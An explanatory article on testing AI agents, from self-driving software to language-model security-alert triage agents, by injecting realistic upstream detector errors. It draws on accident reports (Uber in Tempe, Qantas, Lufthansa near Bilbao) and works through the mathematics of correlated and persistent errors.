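# Testing AI agents with realistic errors from the classifiers and monitors that feed them

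## How errors reach an agent and how a test injects them

Error injection is a test in which engineers deliberately feed a system wrong input and record how it responds. The technique has long been used on computer hardware and software, and by 2018 researchers were applying it to self-driving cars. It suits any AI agent that depends on other systems for information about its surroundings. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on such information, such as driving software, an automatic controller, or a language model with tools. An upstream detector is any sensor, classifier, analyser or monitor that supplies the information.

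Detector errors often follow a pattern. A camera system that fails to detect a cyclist in low sun may keep missing the cyclist for the next two seconds. A security rule that flags a nightly backup as data theft will do so every night. Tests with realistic errors try to reproduce such patterns and measure how the agent responds.

### From the world to the action

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) divides a self-driving car into sensing, perception and driving policy. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw signals. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. The driving policy uses this list to decide whether to brake, steer or accelerate. It does not receive the raw signals, so a pedestrian missing from the list does not affect its decision.

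If W is the real objects around the car and E is the error, the driving policy DP receives W + E, and the car's response is R = DP(W + E). The plus sign is loose notation, since an error can delete an object or add one that isn't there. An error model is a procedure that takes W and returns what a fallible detector would plausibly report. An error model that covers a vehicle's whole sensing and perception system is called a perception error model, or PEM.

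A language-model agent can sit at the end of a similar chain. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do the first sorting of alerts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Detection rules scan computer logs and raise alerts, which the agent takes one at a time. Unlike the driving policy, this agent can look at the evidence behind an alert by searching the surrounding logs. It then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. A dismissed alert may get no further review.

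### The kinds of error

| Error | Definition | In driving | In alert handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (false positive) | A report of something that is not there | A phantom car in an empty lane | An attack alert about a routine software update |
| Miss (false negative) | No report of something that is there | A pedestrian absent from the object list | An intrusion that triggers no rule |
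| Misclassification | A real thing under the wrong label | A cyclist listed as a pedestrian | Password guessing labelled as a web scan |
| Measurement error | A real thing with a wrong quantity | A car 20 metres away, listed at 30 | A wrong time or login count |
| False assurance | An explicit report that all is well when it is not | A self-check that passes a blocked camera | A scanner that calls an infected machine clean |
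| Duplicate report | A second report from the same observation, with no independent evidence | Two trackers on one camera, both reporting the same phantom | Two alerts from one log line |

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) defines the top four by comparing the list of real objects with the list of perceived ones. The rule for pairing objects across the two lists affects the error count. The 2023 paper allows paired objects to be up to 10 metres apart. Under a stricter limit, one large measurement error would count as a miss plus a false alarm.

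Whether an alert is false also depends on what it is meant to report. Many security alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate. Such an alert is correct as a report of the pattern, but an agent that decides about attacks has to treat it as a false alarm.

Unlike a miss, which produces no signal, a false assurance gives the agent a reason to stop looking. But agents can also treat the lack of a signal as assurance. In the alert study, one design, ReAct, lets the model choose each search based on the previous result. It dismissed 98.6% of real attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. This is a correlation, and the alerts with empty searches may have been harder. Still, an empty result shows only that one query found nothing.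 The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

Even an accurate duplicate report can mislead an agent that counts it as independent evidence. For example, the alert data contain one rule for web-server errors and another for repeated errors from the same source. Judging by their descriptions, both rules draw on the same events.

### False-alarm rate, precision and base rate

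The base rate, the false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, and using one in place of another will make a test inject the wrong number of errors. The base rate is how often the thing to be detected occurs. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are right.

Suppose a network logs a million events a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and a detector flags 90 of those 100 along with 0.1% of the harmless events. That makes 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. If 1,000 of the events belonged to attacks instead, the same detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 47%.

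Security writing often blurs the distinction between the share of harmless events that are flagged and the share of alerts that are false. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes another alert-handling system, cites "false-positive rates approaching 99%". This is presumably the share of alerts that are false, meaning a precision near 1%, because a detector that flagged 99% of harmless events would flag almost everything.

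For an agent that sees only alerts, the base rate of real attacks is the detector's precision. In the sample of Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of 1,247 alerts came from attacks, or 18%. Precision varied widely between rules. The two web-server rules were right 220 times out of 220, while a rule for encrypted connections was right 3 times in 276. The base rate also varies between test sets. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) uses one set in which 50 of 100 alerts are real and another in which 5 of 35 are. On the smaller set, an agent that dismissed every alert would score 86% accuracy, compared with 88.57% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did investigate.

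### Why a detector's accuracy says little about safety

An accuracy score averages over errors regardless of their consequences, which depend heavily on timing. In a 2020 paper, Piazzoni and colleagues had simulated driving software follow another car while an error model hid that car for intervals of varying length. More frequent detection helped only until the car was visible about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. The software could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each gap was short.

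In one case from the same paper, brief lapses were the dangerous ones. The software detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame, so its detection score would have been perfect. But the tracker repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian and treated the detection as a new object. The software therefore could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake. Frequent short losses had done little harm in the car-following runs because the car ahead was in the path the whole time.

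The agent matters as much as the situation. Tsegai and colleagues gave six agent designs the same alerts, search tools and language model. Five existing designs wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, while their own design dismissed 3.1%. They built it after studying how the other five failed on the same alerts, so the 3.1% is probably lower than its error rate on new alerts would be. Even so, the existing designs differed so widely that nobody could have predicted how a given agent would do from figures about the detection rules.

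A single accuracy figure is also not enough to judge the agent, because it doesn't separate needless escalations, which take some of an analyst's time, from dismissed attacks, which can leave the intruder in place. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for security agents, points out that an agent that escalates everything catches every attack but saves nobody any work.

### Running the test

A tester runs a fixed scenario without injected errors, runs it again with them, and compares the agent's behaviour. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their scenario is a junction without traffic lights, where a self-driving car must find a gap between five vehicles that have the right of way. A run ends when the car gets across, hits something or stops for good.

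The scenario ran 8,695 times with the injector off and 9,661 times with it on. The injector could hide a car, add a phantom, blank out part of the view, shift positions proportionally or by an angle, or delay the information. A tester also has to decide how long an error lasts. In the intermittent setting, the program decided at random whether to inject an error on every control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, while in the permanent setting it decided once, at the start, and kept any error until the end.

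Collisions occurred in roughly one run in a hundred without injection, and injecting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Hiding or faking the first car in the stream multiplied the odds by 6.09. Doing the same with the third car cut them to 0.24 of the baseline, but that apparent benefit rests on very few crashes.

Testers need to choose the baseline as carefully as the errors they inject. Nascimento and colleagues left ordinary sensor noise on throughout, so they measured the effect of adding errors to that noise. Other researchers use runs with no errors at all, sometimes called golden runs, which show whether the agent can handle the scenario. In one pedestrian scenario in the 2020 paper, the driving software failed even with perfect information, and a tester without that baseline would have blamed the detector.

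The two sets of runs should differ only in the injected errors, but if the junction experiment followed the procedure its paper describes, its two sets must have differed in some other way too. The closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres less in the permanent setting. But the chance of an error in that setting was 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%, about 18% on average, so roughly four in five of these runs contained no injected error. To produce the whole drop, the remaining fifth would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer, which is more than the entire baseline distance. The collision results look sounder, since the odds of a collision at the 1% and 5% settings were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Running each random seed twice, with and without the error, would guard against other differences between the sets.

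### Where to put the error

A tester can corrupt the raw signal and let the real detector process it. The tool in *AVFI* (2019) intercepts a camera image, alters it and passes it to the driving network. Any resulting mistakes are ones the detector really makes. This method requires heavy computation, and it gives the tester little control over the error, because smearing an image may or may not make the detector miss a pedestrian.

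Corrupting the detector's output gives the tester exact control, such as deleting a pedestrian from the object list without needing an image. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) injected errors into both the input images and the lane positions that the vision module reported. However, output injection is limited to the errors somebody thought to include. For example, the error model in the 2023 paper by Piazzoni and colleagues works only on objects that exist in the scene, so it never generates a false alarm.

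With a language-model agent, the tester can also change text, such as the wording of an alert or the result of a search, just before it reaches the model. This doesn't require a detector. But it makes phrasing and layout part of the test, and if the edit is clumsy, the test may measure only whether the model notices the odd format.

Where a tester injects an error also determines whether the agent can find it. If the tester fakes an alert and leaves the logs alone, the logs contain counterevidence, meaning available information sufficient to refute the injected error, and an agent that checks them can recover. If the tester plants the same falsehood consistently in the logs, even a careful agent will be fooled, so the test can't measure its diligence.

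### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay, the agent receives a fixed recording and the tester notes its decisions. Replays take few resources and use real data, but the agent's decisions don't change the recording. If driving software brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the recording still shows the street passing at the original speed. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it observes next. For a car, this generally requires a simulator.

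Only a closed-loop test can show whether an agent recovers from an error. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) corrupted the throttle command of NVIDIA's driving software for 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect. In a run with Baidu's Apollo software, a 30-frame throttle error left no room to stop because of when it occurred. These errors were in the agent's own command rather than a detector's report, but the effect of a phantom or missed detection also depends on whether the agent has time to correct itself.

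The alert study falls in between. Its logs are recorded, but the agent chooses what to search for, so its actions determine what it reads next. The attack unfolds the same way whatever the agent does. That is good enough for an agent that can only dismiss or escalate, but testing one that can disconnect a machine would require a simulated network that responds.

### Random, worst-case and realistic errors

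Random injection chooses the error and its timing at random, which tests whether the agent tolerates disturbances that follow no pattern. Driving software mostly does, because it recalculates many times a second and smooths its inputs, so an error in one frame tends to vanish before it affects the car's motion. Jha and colleagues made 5,000 random injections over several weeks without producing a hazard.

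A worst-case search checks whether any error from a given set can make the agent fail, and when. The same researchers built a statistical model of Apollo to predict which single errors would eliminate the safety margin, and when. They used it to select 561 candidates in under four hours from a list of 98,400, which would have taken 615 days to test one by one. Of the 561, 460 caused hazards when injected, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes. Such a search is very useful for finding weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often they will matter, because it selects errors for their harm, not their likelihood.

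Testers use realistic errors to estimate how often and how badly an agent will fail with a particular detector. The errors must be more than plausible in kind. They have to match the detector's own errors in frequency, duration and grouping, which requires an error model fitted to recorded data. Nascimento and colleagues chose probabilities from 1% to 50% to cover a broad range, so their results can be used to rank the dangers at one junction but not to forecast crashes on a road.

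Errors injected at random lose the grouping that real errors have. In the alert sample, three detection rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. A tester who spread the same number of false alarms evenly across all the rules would get the overall precision right but remove the one pattern a competent agent could use, which is that some rules are almost always wrong.

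## Accident reports on automated systems that acted on wrong detections

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

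### The Tempe collision

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

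| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
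| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The software then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for the plan to work.

The label changes explain only part of the failure. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, but she was walking across it. A correct prediction at the start of that second would probably have been enough to avoid the collision. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's ordinary braking limits.

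### The delay before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

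After the one-second pause, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Hard braking was therefore very unlikely, because an emergency was defined as a case that already needed more than the permitted braking, and a real hazard would need even more after the pause unless it had moved out of the way.

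A car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in one second. But removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds within the same limits would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have used most of the remaining time. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised that limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.

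Any such delay filters out false alarms that are shorter than the delay, but it also makes the response to every real hazard late by the same amount. To choose its length, engineers need to know how long their detector's false alarms last. If they test with false alarms that a program generates at random in each frame, hardly any will last a full second, and the delay will look more effective than it would be against false alarms that persist. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. This is weak evidence, because by then its cars were driving a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph and the software had changed in other ways.

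Filters for bad data can also fail when errors arrive at certain intervals. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down in flight because of false readings of its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Its flight computers compared readings from three units and, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, kept the last valid value for 1.2 seconds when the readings differed significantly. One unit then produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a new spike could arrive just as the hold ran out. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports in *In-flight upset* that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. Testing the filter with one spike at a time would have missed this failure, which would have appeared only in a test with several spikes and a varying gap between them.

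### An injection test for Tempe

A tester could have found the tracking weakness in Uber's software without a night scene or camera images. The test would simulate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The tester would give the software her true position throughout and change only her label, switching it between vehicle, bicycle and other every few tenths of a second. A second version should keep one wrong label throughout, since the steady "bicycle" label also produced a wrong path. Uber's engineers knew about the braking delay because they had designed it. To measure its effect, the tester could hide the pedestrian until just over a second before impact.

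Independent random errors might have exposed the tracking weakness, depending on what they changed. Labels chosen at random in every frame would have erased the tracking history even more often than the real detector did. But noise in the position would have left the label alone, and a wrong label in one frame out of a hundred would probably have done little harm. In the crash, the software was predicting a moving path again within 0.3 seconds of some label changes. The 2020 paper by Piazzoni and colleagues shows the same dependence on repeated interruptions, in a simulation where the tracker kept losing a pedestrian.

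The choice of scenario mattered as much as the choice of error. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to deal with them. Tests that also left out such pedestrians would have had no scene in which to inject the error.

After the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which no longer discarded the tracking history when a label changed. Uber reported that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked more than 4 seconds before impact. This result is encouraging about the new detector but provides little evidence about the new tracking rule, because once the software had the right label, the rule had few label errors left to handle. A better test of the rule would have fed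 the old, changing labels into the new software.

Volvo's simulations have a similar gap because they assumed ideal sensors, so they amount to runs without errors. The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided stronger evidence that the system would have helped by recreating the crash on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

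### Two frozen sensors near Bilbao

After the Qantas accident, Airbus redesigned the A330's filter so that wrong data from any one of the three units could not affect it, as the ATSB records in *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The redesign does not protect against two units that agree on wrong data.

A Lufthansa Airbus A321 had that problem on 5 November 2014, shortly after leaving Bilbao with 109 people on board. The aircraft has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a threshold. According to an interim report by the German air accident investigator, BFU (2015), the reading from sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° about eight minutes after take-off, and the reading from sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° about a minute later. The outside temperature was −35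 °C, and Airbus concluded that the vanes had frozen. An examination of the sensors with the BFU present found no damage or defect that would explain the stuck readings.

A frozen sensor's reading is correct when it freezes and becomes wrong only as the flight changes. These two sensors froze within about a minute of each other during the same climb, which presumably explains why their readings were so close. The threshold for lowering the nose fell as the aircraft gained speed. By 08:03:52 it was 4.2°, while the computers were using a measured angle of about 4.5°. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection immediately lowered the nose. He pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

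As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed a consistency check, the computers used only those two to calculate the angle. Both were frozen, and the computers commanded the nose down without using sensor 3, which was working. The check rejected sensor 3 for disagreeing with the other two at 08:04:54, about a minute after that command, so the rejection doesn't explain the descent.

The check compared each sensor with the average of all three, which makes it more likely to reject the correct sensor when the other two share an error. Suppose the true angle is 1.5° and two sensors are stuck at 4.5°. The average is 3.5°, so each wrong sensor is 1° away from it and the correct one is 2° away. When two sensors share the same error, the correct one is always twice as far from the average as either of them, so it will be the first to cross the rejection threshold, whatever its value.

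The rejection also misled the crew and the technicians on the ground. A fault message pointed to sensor 3, and the technicians suggested checking the values and, if necessary, switching off its data unit. The crew switched it off, saw no change and turned it back on. The technicians did not suspect that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen until they reviewed the readings. At 08:59, after the pilots had been holding the stick back for most of an hour, the crew switched off the data unit for sensor 2, which disabled the protection.

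### An injection test for Bilbao

The matching test in a flight simulator would hold sensors 1 and 2 at nearly the same angle from some point in the climb, leave sensor 3 correct, let the aircraft speed up and then disengage the autopilot. Adding a random offset to each reading would be a poor substitute, because the two sensors have to stay frozen while the flight conditions change.

Testing with independent random errors would almost certainly have missed this failure. Most runs would have contained one bad sensor at a time, which a three-sensor design is meant to handle. Even if a tester had frozen two sensors, their angles would also have had to agree. If each angle were drawn uniformly between 0° and 10°, the two would be within half a degree of each other about one time in ten.

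The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had described the danger almost two years earlier, after all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 jammed during a climb. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2012) warned that two or three sensors blocked at the same angle could make an A320-family aircraft pitch down beyond the crew's control. The suspected cause of the jamming was the cone-shaped plates around the sensors. EASA required an emergency procedure in the flight manual, but told airlines to remove it once they had fitted flat plates. When the Lufthansa crew searched their handbook, they found no procedure that suited the situation.

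The causes differed from case to case. In the 2008 accident near Perpignan, water had entered two of an A320's sensors during rinsing and later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. After Bilbao, EASA found that certain makes of sensor, including some from the manufacturer of the A321's sensors, seemed more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2017) also ordered airlines to replace them. All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number, so three copies of one design were exposed to the same weather. An injection test only needs to include two sensors stuck at the same angle, without predicting whether plates, rinsing or rain will cause the next failure.

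### What accident reports leave out

Each investigation showed that an error pattern occurred in service and that the system handled it badly. That is reason enough to include the pattern in a test, but it isn't a basis for deciding how often to inject it.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The software may have confused pedestrians' labels many times on those trips without consequences, because the pedestrian waited or the operator braked, so the crash does not imply an error rate of one in 50,000 trips. The NTSB report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test fleet but does not count harmless label changes.

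When investigating the Bilbao incident, the BFU received data from several sources on how often individual sensors had become stuck. The analyses used different methods, and the BFU did not fully know them. When it published its interim report, it had yet to determine how likely a similar incident was.

The Qantas case comes closest to giving an error rate. The ATSB knew of only one pitch-down from this flaw in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. With a single event, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. This rate also counts only spikes that got past the filter and pitched an aircraft down. A tester needs the rate of all spikes, including those the filter caught, and that has to come from recordings of ordinary operation, where most errors do no harm.

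## Mathematical analysis of correlated and duplicated errors

The two frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321 agreed with each other, but both were wrong. A second report or alarm is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely to appear when the first is wrong.

### Repeated alarms

Suppose one login in 1,000 on a company's network belongs to an intruder, and a detector flags 90% of intruders' logins and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 logins, 100 belong to intruders, and 90 of these set off an alarm. The 99,900 harmless logins set off 999 false alarms. Therefore, 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

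Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks the same logins. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it also flags 81 of the 90 intruders and about 10 of the 999 harmless logins that the first one flagged. A login that both detectors flag then belongs to an intruder in 81 of 91 cases, or about 89%. If the second alarm is only a copy of the first, perhaps because a program forwards every alarm to another system, all 90 real alarms and all 999 false ones arrive twice, and the probability that a flagged login belongs to an intruder stays at 8%.

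The same calculation can be done with odds. Before any alarm, the odds of an intruder are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely for an intruder's login as for a harmless one (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. An independent second alarm multiplies them by 90 again, giving 8,100 to 999. A copy of the first alarm leaves the odds at 90 to 999, because it always follows the original, whether the original is right or wrong.

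Real detectors often fall between these extremes. Suppose both detectors tend to flag logins from hotel networks, so that a false alarm from one raises the chance of a false alarm from the other from 1% to 10%. Both detectors then flag 81 intruders and about 100 harmless logins, so a login flagged by both has a 45% chance of being an intruder. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, that chance falls to 14%.

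Even a small correlation between two detectors' errors can make them err together much more often. If each detector errs at rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that one errs when the other has erred is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 1%, a correlation of 0.09 raises that chance from 1% to about 10%. Two detectors that each miss one intruder in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but about one in 10,000 if their misses had a correlation of 0.1.

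A tester who injects a pair of alarms chooses where the second one comes from, and can therefore calculate the correct probability for each origin. The tester could show an agent the same pair several times, changing only the information about where the alarms came from. If the agent is equally confident each time, it is ignoring that information.

### The effective number of reports

For measurements such as distances, a formula gives the number of independent reports that a group of correlated ones is worth. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit it to the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler. If k reports have normally distributed errors, all with the same variance and with the same correlation ρ between every pair, they are worth

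k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. The formula reflects what happens when an agent averages the reports. Averaging k independent reports divides the variance of the error by k. When the errors are correlated, the part that they share doesn't cancel, and the average is less precise.

Suppose ten estimates of the distance to a car each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.32 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten estimates are equivalent to 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent ones, and the average has a typical error of 0.74 metres. Adding more estimates hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and here that limit is 2.

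The assumption of equal correlations is often wrong. On the A321, sensors 1 and 2 shared an error that sensor 3 did not have, so no single value of ρ describes the group. Treating the frozen pair as roughly one report and sensor 3 as another would be better.

The formula is also only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for a simple case in which a source forms a view about a hidden fact and three reports relay that view, each of which may relay it incorrectly. Any one report is right 65% of the time. The table shows how much three agreeing reports are worth.

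| Correlation between reports | Worth by the formula | Exact worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is up to 10% too high here, and the error can be larger when false alarms are rare. In the hotel example, the first alarm multiplies the odds by 90 and the second by 9, for a combined factor of 810. This is equivalent to 1.49 independent alarms, but the formula gives 1.83 with a correlation of 0.09.

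The exact values are also evidence against counting each source once however many reports it produces, as some designers do. That rule is right for exact copies but discards evidence whenever the reports contain separate errors. Shao and colleagues then tested how language models weigh such reports.

### Errors that persist over time

A single detector can also repeat the same mistake frame after frame. The simplest model of this is a two-state Markov chain. In each frame the detector either detects an object or misses it, and the chance of a miss in the next frame depends only on whether it missed the object in the current one.

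Two detectors each miss an object in 10% of frames. The first detector's misses are independent, but after the second misses a frame, it misses the next one 90% of the time. For the second detector's overall miss rate to stay at 10%, gaps in detection must begin as often as they end. A gap ends after 10% of missed frames, or 1% of all frames, so gaps must also begin at a rate of 1% of all frames. Since the detector sees the object in 90% of frames, the chance that a miss follows a detection is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

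| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a miss after a detection | 10% | 1.1% |
| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing ten given consecutive frames | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |
| Chance of detecting in ten given consecutive frames | 35% | 81% |

If misses are independent, the probability of missing ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. The persistent detector misses the first frame with probability 0.1 and, after a miss, misses the next frame with probability 0.9, so it misses all ten with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. At ten frames a second, a ten-minute drive with an object constantly in view would contain about 23 detection gaps of a second or longer. With independent misses, such a gap would occur in about one drive in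 two million.

Whether persistent errors do more harm than independent ones depends on what the agent needs. If a car can stop as long as it detects an obstacle once in ten frames, persistence raises the chance of failure from almost nothing to 4%. But if its tracker needs ten detections in a row to estimate a pedestrian's speed, persistence cuts the chance of failure from 65% to 19%. The second case occurred in the 2020 simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, where the tracker kept losing a pedestrian. Testing with independent errors can therefore make a test either too easy or too hard.

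Persistence also makes recordings less informative than they look. For the persistent detector in the table, 17 frames give as much information about the miss rate as one independent frame, so the 6,000 frames of a ten-minute recording give about as much as 350 independent frames.

A weakness of the two-state chain is that a gap is equally likely to end in every frame, however long it has lasted. Real gaps may be of different kinds, such as brief flicker and a long period behind a parked lorry. Suppose nine gaps in ten last one frame and the tenth lasts 91 frames. The average is again ten frames, and the overall miss rate can still be 10%. But one gap in ten now lasts about nine seconds, while in the chain only about one in 13,000 lasts that long. In reviewing earlier work, Piazzoni and colleagues note that researchers have fitted more flexible Markov models to sensor errors.

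### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

Developers commonly summarise a classifier's performance in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports each label for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) combines this table with a model of the controller to calculate how often the whole system will do what it should.

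In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells and observes a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, a harmless object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. The researchers write these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen.

The calculation covers every possible state of the car, meaning every combination of position and speed. In each state, the label that the classifier reports determines how the controller changes the car's position and speed, and the confusion matrix gives the probability of each label. Adding the probabilities of all labels that lead to the same next state gives a Markov chain for the whole system. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the car meets the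 requirement.

The classifier in the example labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 can slow by one unit per step and needs all ten steps to stop in time. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, so the car needs one of them in each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" in the tenth. The probability that it stops where it should is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, which is about 0.0895. Badithela and colleagues mistakenly give it as about 0.895.

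A slower car does better because it has more chances to recover from a wrong label. Tuning the classifier to recognise more pedestrians also produces more false alarms. The car is then more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily, so neither setting is best for both requirements.

The 9% figure assumes that the classifier draws a new label independently at every step. If it drew one label and kept it for the whole approach, the confusion matrix would be the same, but the car would receive "pedestrian" throughout with probability 10/15 and stop correctly 67% of the time.

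### A vision system for taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

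The researchers divided the distance into five zones and the angle into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images. It classified the zone correctly in 62% of them and the heading in 70%. It classified left headings correctly 96% of the time but right headings only 52%. When the aircraft was in the outermost left zone, TaxiNet placed it in the centre in 38% of images.

Their published model can be used to trace how such errors lead to a failure. When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the readings make the controller go straight in 61% of steps, turn right in 27% and turn left in 12%. After an unnecessary right turn, the simulated aircraft is right of the centre line and heading right. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35° limit. Multiplying 27% by 3.7% gives a 1% chance of going from a perfect position to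 a failure in two steps.

A model checker does the same for every possible route. For one version of the model with a limit of 30 steps, the check took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the neural network. To allow for the limited number of images, the team also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability. These took much longer, and the program could not handle a limit of more than four steps within two hours.

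Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after a set number of rejections in a row it enters a safe state. In the data, 82.1% of images passed, and accuracy on those was higher, at 66% for position and 76% for heading. The researchers found that the safeguard reduced the probability of failure and that the system would very rarely have to enter the safe state.

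### Testing the independence assumption

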